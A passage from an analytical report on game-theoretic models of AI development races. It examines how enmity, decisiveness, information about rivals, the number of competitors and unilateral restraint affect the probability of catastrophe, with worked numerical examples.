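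Adding teams usually reduces safety. When teams have no information, each team in a larger field is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about causing a disaster by winning, but cutting safety is still as likely to turn a loss into a win. Later models with other assumptions give results in the same direction. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of it from safety to speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that having more AI companies gives each one a stronger incentive to race.

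The exception is a race with private information in which skill matters a great deal. Only teams with low capability take risks in such a race, and the winner is less likely to be one of them when there are more teams. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. But at μ = 3, it is 8% for two teams and 17% for five. The two risks are equal, at about 5%, when μ is about 3.8, so extra competitors help only when the race is already fairly safe.

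A larger μ reduces the risk in all three versions, because cutting safety gives less advantage. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little to change μ, since it depends mostly on the technology, but they suggest steering research towards approaches that offer little reward for taking risks. They think people can do more to reduce enmity, through trust, shared discoveries, joint projects or mergers.

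Bova and colleagues study one way to reduce the effect of enmity, a windfall clause, in which companies promise in advance to give a share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. The loser then misses out on less, provided it prefers the causes to the winner. Suppose enmity is 0.5, the companies pledge half the prize, and each regards the donations as only 20% as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formula, the companies then behave as if enmity were 0.28. In the no-information example, this would reduce the risk of disaster from 60% to 28%.

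Aschenbrenner's proposal to offer China a share of the benefits could work similarly, but he wants to make the offer only after the United States has nearly won, which would be too late to make the race itself safer. An earlier promise would be harder to believe, because a state with a decisive advantage could break it. Bova and colleagues have the same worry about companies, which might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

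### Would the builder do better to stand aside?

Every team in the model races and chooses only how safely to do so. A state considering a defensive AI can also choose not to build it. Armstrong and colleagues do not examine this choice, so the calculation below is this report's own extension of their model. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave the option of staying out to future work, but note that most states have never invested in a nuclear weapons programme.

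If two teams, a builder and its rival, both race with no information and μ = 0.5, each has a safety level s of 0.25/e (or 1, if enmity e is 0.25 or less) and an expected payoff of s(1 − e/2). If the builder stands aside, the rival is certain to win and gains nothing by cutting safety. Assuming the rival then chooses complete safety, the builder's payoff is 1 − e.

| Enmity | Safety level if both race | Builder's payoff from racing | Builder's payoff from standing aside |
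|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Standing aside is better for the builder when enmity is between about 0.30 and 0.82, and racing is better outside that range. With little enmity, the teams race safely enough that trying to win is worth the risk. With extreme enmity, the race is very dangerous, but the builder has almost nothing to lose because it considers the rival's victory nearly as bad as a disaster. In between, the builder does better by standing aside because the race is still dangerous and a disaster would be much worse than the rival's victory.

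When enmity (e) is 0.5 and the builder races, there is a 50% chance of disaster, a 25% chance that the builder wins safely and a 25% chance that the rival does. If the builder stands aside, the rival is certain to win safely. Building therefore raises the risk of disaster by 50 percentage points and lowers the risk of domination by 75. By the break-even rule, building is worse if disaster is more than 1.5 times as bad as domination. At this level of enmity it is twice as bad, so the defence does more harm than the threat.

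The result depends heavily on how safe the rival would be without competition. At an enmity of e = 0.5, standing aside is worth 0.5 times the rival's safety level, while racing is worth 0.375. Racing is therefore better if the rival's safety level would be below 0.75. If it would be below about 0.73, racing is better at any level of enmity. This argument would not persuade a builder to stand aside if it believes its rival is careless by nature, as Amodei believes of Chinese projects.

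The rival also has to know that the builder has withdrawn. If the builder withdraws in secret, the rival keeps cutting safety as if it still had a competitor. At e = 0.5, the rival's safety level stays at 0.5 and the builder's payoff falls to 0.25. In this model, secret restraint is worse for the builder than racing at every level of enmity above zero. A builder that decides to hold back would need to prove it, perhaps by letting the rival's inspectors into its data centres.

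The range in which the builder should stand aside also depends on the value of skill, μ. At μ = 0.4 the race is more dangerous, and the range widens to about 0.23–0.87. If μ is above about 0.69, the race is safe enough that standing aside is never the better choice.

With more than two teams, the race continues after the builder withdraws. Suppose there are three teams, with e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5. If all of them race, the safety level is 0.33 and each has an expected payoff of 0.22. If the builder withdraws openly, the other two raise their safety only to 0.5, and the builder gets 0.25. The builder still gains by withdrawing, but much less than when it had a single rival. Similarly, Gan models AI companies that choose how much computing power to spend on making their systems more capable, and finds that when one company slows to the pace that would be best for all of them together, its rivals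 slow only part of the way.

There is also a bargaining problem. With two teams and e = 0.5, the builder gets 0.5 if it withdraws but 1 if the rival withdraws instead, and the rival faces the same choice. Each therefore prefers that the other withdraw, and a rival that expects the builder to do so has a strong incentive to continue.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, reaches a different result because it treats the risk of losing control as fixed. When that risk is high enough, the post's calculations produce the same trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. With the risk fixed, if one side is going to race anyway, the other always does better to join unless disaster is certain, because joining adds no danger and might let it win. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a second competitor makes both sides less careful, so joining adds danger. Whether the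 builder should stand aside then depends on how much its joining changes the rival's behaviour.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Each team in the model chooses a safety level once and keeps it until someone wins. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, one commenter objects that a laboratory may invest far more in safety once its leaders believe their work threatens human survival. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay training its next model is a modest example.

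Restraint may be easier to sustain if teams can respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up, pause and resume at any time. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research advances. If the danger beyond the threshold is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kinds they compare. If it is intermediate, the firms may either race or keep to a safer pace, and if it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm can also pause alone and benefit from its rival's own wish to avoid disaster, which isn't possible when each team chooses its safety level only once.

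Repeated choices can also make cutting corners more tempting. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers sell products throughout the race and share the market in proportion to their speed, so a careless developer profits long before the race ends. However, *To regulate or not* (2019) includes the possibility that a careless developer suffers a setback and loses everything it has gained. This private loss is a stronger reason for caution than a small increase in a risk that everyone shares. Moving from one decision to many therefore doesn't always have the same effect on safety.

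The model assumes that there is one winner and that only the winner's safety matters, but the loser may finish its own system later or cause a disaster while testing it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lists this simplification among the limits of its own two-state model, which also ends when one state succeeds.

Emery-Xu and colleagues let the overall safety level depend partly on the loser, and they find that the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser counts. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, and the state that is behind usually takes fewer of them. If winner and loser count equally, their formula gives a safety level of 0.375 instead of 0.5 for two teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5 (assuming no information and no luck). The payoff from racing falls from 0.375 to 0.28, while the payoff from standing aside stays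 at 0.5. This strengthens the case for staying out, because a builder without a project cannot cause an accident with one.

The model assumes that everyone feels the same enmity, but a defender would want to separate the builder's enmity from the rival's. The builder's enmity is how bad the rival's success would be for the builder, and it determines what the builder loses by standing aside. The rival's enmity determines how much safety the rival will give up to win.

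Suppose μ is 0.5, the builder's enmity is 0.25 and the rival's is 0.75. In the no-information case, a numerical solution gives a safety level of about 0.61 for the builder and 0.53 for the rival. If the rival's enmity were also 0.25, the builder would choose complete safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar effect when states differ in how bad they consider a disaster. They assume that democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding one, and find that a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

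The difference also affects whether to race at all. Against an equally mild rival, this builder gets 0.88 by racing and 0.75 by standing aside. Against the hostile one, it gets 0.48 by racing but still gets 0.75 by standing aside if the rival is safe once it has no competitor. A rival's determination to win therefore does not prove that the builder must compete. A government desperate not to lose may do little harm if it wins, though it may also be desperate because it has plans for its victory that the builder has good reason to fear.

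Enmity has a maximum of 1, so no team in the model would prefer disaster to a rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that would take the slogan "Better dead than Red" literally, but don't analyze them. If the same formula still holds, two teams with an enmity of 1.5 and μ = 0.5 would choose a safety level of only 0.17. Letting the other win would be worth −0.5 to each team, less than disaster, so neither would stand aside.

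Low enmity can represent a disaster that does more harm than winning does good, although Roussel and colleagues say that their model allows for this and that of Armstrong and colleagues does not. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and disaster is worth −4. Losing is then one fifth of the way from victory to disaster, so enmity is 0.2. Someone who comes to believe that a disaster would be far worse than they had thought has, in effect, lowered their enmity without feeling any warmer towards the rival. Warnings about extinction and efforts to build trust can therefore have the same effect on safety.

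Enmity reduces safety in this model only because each team can influence the chance of disaster. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the loss from a disaster appears in the same form in every competitor's payoff and cancels out when a competitor compares waiting with deploying, so the size of the loss doesn't affect the decision. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that everyone suffers equally, but in their model a team that cuts safety makes disaster more likely if it wins, so the loss still affects its decision.

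The model assumes that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by a full unit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition does not always reduce safety, since legal liability and the benefits of reliable systems can reward careful developers. For example, a company whose AI deletes its customers' files will not stay ahead for long. If a unit of safety lowered the score by only half a unit, the effect would be the same as doubling μ, and the risk in the no-information example would fall from 60% to 20%. If safety did not lower the score, enmity would do no harm.

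Whether or not they are in a race, developers have reason to take precautions that benefit them overall. The danger is that they will skip precautions that set them back, such as withholding a finished model for months. Developers can also, to some extent, choose their safety effort and their speed separately. In an illustrative scenario from Gan, three companies race at full speed with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Requiring each company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety reduces this to 54%, while a common limit on the share of computing power used to make AI more capable reduces it to 4%. A builder could therefore spend heavily on safety research and still make the race dangerous by setting a fast pace.

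## How a close race and knowledge of rivals change the risk

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the race-to-the-precipice model, which makes it possible to examine separately how much a small lead is worth, how close two rival states are, and what they know about each other.

### How much a small lead is worth

A state's score is still its capability minus its safety level. If its score is higher than its rival's by d, it wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × d)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the scores. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning at m = 5 and an 88% chance at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the state with the higher score becomes certain to win, as in the original model.

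Cutting safety brings a larger advantage in a more decisive race. In the earlier example, two states have an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.4, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Both choose complete safety if m is below about 4.5. The risk of disaster is 8% at m = 5, 40% at m = 10 and 52% at m = 20, and it approaches the original 60% as m rises further. Gan finds the same tendency among three AI companies competing for a commercial prize. The probability of catastrophe in his main scenario is 75%, falling to 49% if a head start counts for half as much and rising to 81% if it counts for twice as much.

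Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much an extra year of work would help. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast well how much longer a bomb would take. It spent heavily on speed and later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change in behavior partly to rising decisiveness, but the United States had also entered the war, which would have raised enmity.

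They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. If developers can reliably improve AI by training similar models with more computing power, AI fits that description better than early fission research did.

### What rivals know about each other

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which states know neither side's capability, only their own, or both. Suppose two states know they are equally capable. If one lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4, and winning is worth es more than losing, where e is enmity. But the cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/2, because it already had an even chance of winning. The gain and loss are equal when s = 2/(me), which is 0.4 if m is 10 and e is 0.5.

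The table gives the risk of disaster in the same example. A gap of 0.4 is the largest possible.

| | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state knows any capability | 8% | 40% | 52% |
| Both know that they are level | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Both know that one is 0.4 ahead | 6% | 29% | 34% |

Learning the rival's capability can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. States that discover a wide gap cut safety less, because the leader can take precautions and still stay ahead, while the laggard would have to give up a great deal of safety to overtake it. At m = 10, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.77 and the laggard 0.51. If the states discover that they are evenly matched, both drop to 0.4, since even a small cut in safety might decide the race.

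Armstrong and colleagues found that a race could be riskier when all capabilities were public than when each team knew only its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this holds only in a decisive race. In their example, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, public information is more dangerous when m, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6, and private information is more dangerous when m is lower. As m falls and luck matters more, states that know they are level quickly become more careful. A weak state that knows only its own capability changes less, because the danger in its case comes mostly from believing it is probably behind.

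Another part of the original finding still holds. At every level of decisiveness, states that don't know any state's capability, including their own, are at least as safe as states that know only their own. This has little practical use because a government can hardly avoid learning how its own project is doing.

The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of private information. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly instead of giving up. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have avoided the race by proving its claims, though it had no lead to prove. They contrast this with the launch of Sputnik, which publicly showed that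 the two countries were close in space technology and led President Eisenhower to speed up a delayed satellite programme. These cases fit the model, but they are better evidence about speed than about safety, and the researchers chose them as illustrations.

A builder can know how capable a rival is without having its technology. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every company immediately publishes its capability findings. No company could then get ahead, and in his main scenario the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. Real companies, however, publish late and keep some research private. Publication would also give foreign rivals the findings, which a builder worried about domination wants to prevent.

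### When the laggard gambles

A wide gap is reassuring in the model above, where states choose their safety levels once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn over time and decide when to deploy a technology. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and has a chance of moving up a level in each period. At levels 1 and 2, a state can wait or deploy the most advanced version it knows how to build. At level 2, it can also deploy a less capable version that it understands better. The most advanced version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without risk.

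If two equally advanced states both wait, each has an even chance of mastering the technology first, so each expects to lose e/2. Suppose the better-understood version would end the race in a given period with probability w and cause a disaster with probability d. Deploying it reduces a state's expected loss by w × e/2 but adds d, so deploying is worthwhile if e × w is greater than 2d. If enmity (e) is low enough, both states wait and there is no risk.

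A laggard faces a harder choice, because even the less capable version is new to it. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which research is too slow for anyone to catch up soon:

- The less capable version has a 20% chance of ending the race in each period. It carries a 1% risk of disaster for the leader and a 10% risk for the laggard.
- The leader's most advanced version has a 30% chance of ending the race and a 10% risk of disaster.

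With enmity at 0.4, the laggard does better by waiting. The leader deploys the less capable version until the race ends, with a 5% probability of disaster. With enmity at 0.8, the laggard would rather risk disaster than let the leader win. Each state is then equally likely to end the race, but the probability of disaster is 50% if the laggard ends it, so the overall risk is 27.5%. If the laggard caught up, it could deploy the same version at a 1% risk, and the overall risk would return to 5%.

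A laggard therefore takes more risk than the leader when enmity is high and its inferior technology still gives it a real chance of winning. In the example, it gambles once enmity exceeds about 0.47. If either condition fails, it waits, and the danger may rise as it catches up. Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern for cases where the better-understood version is nearly safe, the most advanced version is moderately risky, and research is either very slow or very fast. They find similar results with three states. The leader may respond to a reckless laggard by taking more risk, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

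A close race can be safer than one with a desperate laggard. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a level state can wait for safer technology and still have an even chance of winning. But in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a race between states that know they are level is more dangerous than one with a wide, known gap, because level states have only one chance to act and each tries to edge ahead. Closeness should therefore be most dangerous near the end of a race, when neither side expects another chance.

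### When safer technology leads to more risk

Stafford and colleagues also find that a safety advance can make disaster more likely. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3, a well-understood version carries a 5% risk of disaster, and the risk of the most advanced version varies. If that risk is above about 20%, neither state deploys anything while one is behind, and when they are level, both use only the well-understood version. If it is below about 17%, both states always deploy the most advanced version they have.

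Suppose safety researchers reduce the risk of the most advanced version from 21% to 16%. With the example's other numbers unchanged, the overall probability of disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%, because states that would have waited now deploy. Further improvements would lower the overall risk, but even if the most advanced version became almost as safe as the well-understood one, that risk would be about 5%, slightly higher than the original 4%.

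This can happen only if danger was keeping the states from deploying their most dangerous systems. When enmity is so high that both already deploy them, making those systems safer reduces the risk. Gan's companies also respond to safer technology by going faster, but they lose only part of the benefit. When safety research becomes 25% more productive in his main scenario, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the companies kept the same pace. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%.

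A builder that gives its rival a safety technique to prevent an accident could prompt the rival to deploy a system it had been holding back. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share an advance until it makes the technology much safer, or first make a less powerful version safe so that states prefer that version.

### Splitting an industry among more developers

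The number of competitors affects the risk even if no firm learns anything new about its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when more firms share the same total resources, the industry as a whole moves faster and AGI, if it arrives, is more likely to end in catastrophe. Giving every firm more resources also brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. According to the University of Chicago Harris School (2026), where two of the three economists work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each then has enough for both safety and speed. A firm can also slow its competitors by convincingly committing to a slower pace.

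Each company in Gan's model has its own computing power rather than a share of a fixed pool. The probability of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Companies devote 11% of their computing power to making AI more capable when there are two of them, and 50% when there are three. For these figures, Gan assumes that the industry's total danger at any given pace doesn't depend on the number of companies. If each new company adds danger, companies may slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

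Polborn (2025), one of the three economists behind the AGI model, had earlier reached the opposite result in a model of reckless competition. In that model, danger appears once there are two competitors, additional ones make everyone less reckless, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels of risk can persist. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may deploy too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also wait too long to learn from a rival's experience. Deploying too early is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. The claim that splitting an industry adds danger is therefore well supported for races with a large prize for arriving first, but it does not hold for all competition.

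Evolutionary models by Han and colleagues, such as *To regulate or not*, show how unsafe behaviour can spread when developers copy whoever earns more. Suppose careless developers work s times as fast as careful ones, lose everything with probability p, and compete for a prize that outweighs all other income. Developers would earn more if all were careful whenever p is above 1 − 1/s, but carelessness still spreads when p is below 1 − 1/(3s), because a careless developer takes the whole prize from a careful one. When s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%, and at any risk between them carelessness spreads even though developers would earn more if all were careful. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* finds that this conflict shrinks when some developers are much better connected and more influential than others.

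### Far ahead, level or far behind

What a defender should do depends on its position. The table again uses the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, with m = 10, an enmity of 0.5 and a gap that both sides know. Percentages are rounded.

| Builder's position | Disaster | Builder wins safely | Rival wins safely | Builder's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 ahead | 29% | 62% | 10% | 0.67 |
| Level | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.30 |
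| 0.4 behind | 29% | 10% | 62% | 0.41 |

A builder is worse off level with its rival than far behind, because a level race is so likely to end in disaster. The exception is a builder that considers defeat almost as bad as disaster. At an enmity of 0.9, for example, a builder's payoff is 0.12 if it is level and 0.08 if it is 0.4 behind.

At an enmity of 0.5, a builder that stands aside gets a payoff of 0.50 if its rival then chooses complete safety. Building is therefore better for a builder that is far ahead, and standing aside is better for one that is level or far behind. By the break-even rule, the defence does more harm than good if disaster is more than 3.2 times as bad as domination for the builder that is ahead, or more than about 1.3 times as bad for the other two. But a level builder does better to race if the rival's safety level would be below 0.6 even without competition. For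 a builder that is far behind, that threshold is about 0.81.

These figures support Aschenbrenner's preference for a long lead, but the lead has to be long enough to discourage the rival. Stafford and colleagues find that the danger is often lowest when a laggard has little chance of winning even by cutting corners. The American chip controls that Amodei favours could put China in that position. But if the controls left China only moderately behind, with still-powerful AI and a strong fear of defeat, they could give it a reason to cut corners. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating the size of the gap as the main thing to manage, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

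A builder that is far ahead also has reason to prove it, because its rival might otherwise race, wrongly thinking the two are close. If they are level and the race is decisive, the builder has reason to keep its capability private. Amodei's outside evaluators would learn how capable each company's models are as well as how safe. If they published everything they found, close rivals could learn that a small cut in safety might be enough to win.

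## When holding back pays although the rival goes on

In the models above, holding back helps the builder mainly by making the rival more careful. Roussel and colleagues show that a state may do better to hold back even if its rival carries on exactly as before, as a supporter of racing could argue it will. This holds provided the state considers loss of control much worse than defeat. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe.

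### The threshold for holding back alone

Two states each choose between racing, at a safety level of s = 0.85, and holding back, at a safety level of 1. The 15% risk of disaster in a race is a rough estimate based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1 to a state, the rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, and a disaster is worth −C. The winner's advantage, W, lies between 0 and 1, but C has no upper limit. Enmity in this model is W/(1 + C).

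If both states make the same choice, a state with a lead of Δ wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is the base of natural logarithms (about 2.72), not enmity as in earlier formulas. If neither state leads, each has a probability of 0.5. The smaller σ is, the more a small lead matters. In effect, σ measures luck. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one state always wins. σ is the inverse of decisiveness in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

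A state that holds back while its rival races is slower, which divides its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. Q is the builder's chance of winning if it holds back while the rival races.

1. Holding back lowers the builder's chance of winning from P to Q. The rival gets the wins that the builder gives up, at the same risk of disaster, so the builder loses W whenever the outcome is safe. The expected cost is (P − Q)sW.
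2. With probability Q the builder wins anyway, and its system is then completely safe. It has removed a risk of 1 − s that its payoff would fall from 1 to −C. The expected benefit is Q(1 − s)(1 + C).
3. The benefit is at least as large as the cost if (1 − s)(1 + C) ≥ sW(P/Q − 1). Because P/Q − 1 = (e^B − 1)(1 − P), holding back alone pays if **C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)](e^B − 1)(1 − P) − 1**.

For level states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5 and e^B is about 4.48. The threshold is (0.85/0.15) × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.9, so the builder should hold back alone if its enmity is below about 0.10. If luck matters more and σ is 0.2, the threshold falls to about 2.2, and the builder should hold back alone if its enmity is below 0.32.

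If the rival also holds back, the threshold drops to [W/(1 − s)](1 − e^(−B))(1 − P) − 1. The table gives both thresholds for level states.

| | C needed to hold back alone | C needed if the rival also holds back | Chance of winning after holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1, W = 1, 15% risk | 8.9 | 1.6 | 18% |
| σ = 0.2, W = 1, 15% risk | 2.2 | 0.8 | 32% |
| σ = 0.1, W = 0.7, 15% risk | 5.9 | 0.8 | 18% |
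| σ = 0.1, W = 1, 30% risk | 21.3 | 0.6 | 5% |

A state that regards subjection to its rival as no better than extinction has W = 1 and C = 0, so it races in all these cases. Doubling the risk of a race from 15% to 30% makes it easier for the two states to stop together but harder for one to stop alone. This is because each point of safety a state gives up adds a point of speed, so a more reckless rival is also faster. In this model, learning that racing is more dangerous than people thought would not by itself persuade a builder to stop alone.

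Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. These are evidence of growing concern, but C depends on how much worse people think a disaster would be than a rival's victory, and hardly any of these sources measured that.

Holding back is also milder here than a real halt. A level state that holds back still has an 18% or 32% chance of winning against a racing rival, as if it were continuing carefully. If it had no chance of winning, Q and the benefit in step 2 would both be zero, and no value of C would justify stopping alone.

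Quitting altogether could still be the better choice if it made the rival more careful. If the rival's risk fell from 15% to 5%, for example, a builder level with its rival and with W = 1 should quit if C is above 4.25. If the rival doesn't become more careful, the argument for unilateral restraint in this model depends on the chance that the careful side finishes first.

### Four strategic worlds

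The two thresholds differ for a leader and a laggard because the leader gives up less of its chance of winning by being careful. Comparing the thresholds gives four cases, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. In "Preemption" both states race. In "Trust" they either both race or both hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. In "Subversion" the leader holds back while the laggard races to overtake it, and in "Safe Harmony" both hold back.

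The next table applies their formulas with σ = 0.1 and W = 1, assuming that both states have the same C.

| Leader's lead (Δ) | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | none | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | none | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | C below 1.4 | none | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

With a lead of 0.1 and C = 6, the laggard would race if it expected the leader to race. But whatever the laggard does, the leader does better by holding back, and once the laggard realises this, it does better by holding back too. Safe Harmony is therefore possible even when only the leader is willing to stop alone, if the laggard fears disaster enough.

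With a lead of 0.2 and C = 2, the leader still holds back but the laggard races. The leader has an 88% chance of winning if both race and a 62% chance if it holds back alone. It accepts the lower chance because a safe win is worth much more to it than a risky one. A builder with a long lead may therefore do better by being careful, even against a rival that takes advantage of its caution.

### When a larger disaster deters nobody

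*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the size of the disaster. In its model, two states are close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π its system is safe and brings a prize of V, and with probability 1 − π it causes a disaster that costs each state D. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- πV − I − (1 − π)D for deploying first
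- −(1 − π)D for letting the rival deploy first

The disaster term is the same in both cases and cancels out, so deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Take the invented values π = 0.8, V = 3, I = 1 and D = 20. A state expects −2.6 if it deploys and −4 if it waits. If the disaster were twice as bad, it would expect −6.6 and −8. Deploying is better by 1.4 in both cases, although the state expects to end up worse off than if neither state had deployed. The paper calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". With these values of π and I, the range is 1.25 to 6.25 when D is 20, and 1.25 to 11.25 when D is 40.

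A disaster harms both states equally in Roussel and colleagues' model and in the suicide-region model, so equal harm cannot explain their different results. The models differ in how restraint affects the probability of disaster. In Roussel and colleagues' model with σ = 0.1, when a state level with its rival holds back alone, that probability falls from 15% to about 12%, because the careful state might win. In the suicide-region model, the rival immediately deploys an equally dangerous system, so the probability stays at 20%. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike first can expect peace to continue, so a worse war is a stronger reason not to strike.

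The disaster term cancels only if the rival deploys immediately. The same model assumes that a system's chance of being safe rises with research time, as π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on research and λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.5 a year, and the builder could deploy after two years but the rival would need three, the builder's system would have a 63% chance of being safe and the rival's a 78% chance. The extra year makes a disaster less likely, so the size of the disaster matters again. With V = 3 and I = 1 as before, the builder does better to let the rival go first if D is above about 6.

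A larger potential disaster can also give a builder more reason to race if it thinks its own system is safer than the rival's. Deploying first then brings an extra benefit of D × (π of its own system − π of the rival's). *Strategic Preemption* calls this the "saviour premium" and gives Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman as examples of leaders who justify racing by their own greater care. With D = 20 and a difference of 10 percentage points, the premium is 2. A serious accident that raised estimates of D would make such a builder more eager to deploy, but would have the opposite effect on a builder that thinks its rival is more careful. At most one of two rivals can be the more careful one, so each should be suspicious of a belief that supports its own project.

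If outside inspectors confirmed that the rival could not deploy for years, the leader could wait until its own system was worth deploying despite the risk. But a laggard that learned the leader was about to finish might deploy an unsafe system first. The paper therefore recommends combining monitoring with a promise to share the prize. In the example with D = 20, guaranteeing the loser about 44% of the prize would remove the suicide region.

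### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

Restraint can prevent a disaster when the rival is also holding back, even if it is useless against a rival that races. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derive a simple test for when this benefit is enough to make restraint stable.

In their model, the first country to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. Countries that make the same choice have equal chances of coming first, but one that holds back while the other races has a smaller chance, x. If either races, both lose c because of the risks of hurried development. When the rival holds back, the builder gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by racing and loses c. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss, and a coordination game, also called a trust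 dilemma, if it is smaller.

Suppose that A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, which makes the gain 2.

| Builder | Rival | Builder's payoff if c = 1 | Builder's payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 6 | 6 |
| Races | Holds back | 7 | 5 |
| Holds back | Races | 3 | 1 |
| Races | Races | 5 | 3 |

When c is 1, the builder would break a treaty even if it were certain the rival was keeping it, so a treaty would have to change the payoffs, for example by punishing violations. When c is 3, the builder wants to keep the treaty as long as the rival does, so inspections that reassure both sides might be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute the first view of the race to supporters of racing, and Katzke and Futerman argue for the second.

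The answer depends on what governments believe about c, and Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments believe the same thing. If the builder's government thinks c is 3 and the rival's thinks it is 1, the builder's government sees a problem of trust but has good reason not to trust the rival. Convincing the rival's government of the danger could then help more than assuring it of the builder's good intentions.

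If the rival races, the builder does better by 2 if it races too, whether c is 1 or 3, because it loses c either way. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racing country might increase the risk. If the builder's own racing added more than 2 to its loss, it would do better to hold back even though the rival raced.

Repeated decisions can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues also model countries that choose again in every round until AGI arrives and earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Each country can threaten to race permanently if the other races once. In the example with c = 1, suppose that in a round without AGI each country earns 1 if both hold back and 0.5 if both race, while a country that races alone earns 1.5. Restraint is then stable if the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below 50%. Above that, the threat of future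 punishment is too weak. An agreement that works while AGI is distant could therefore fail as it approaches. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), suggests that risks that accumulate on the way to AGI could instead create conditions for cooperation.

### Holding back from the front

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader can also reduce the risk by pausing while a safety threshold rises. Each of two firms can choose any speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at any time, and the threshold rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster, which would end both firms' profits, is possible only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The hazard depends on how far the leader is above the threshold, not on its speed, so a leader that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until the threshold catches up.

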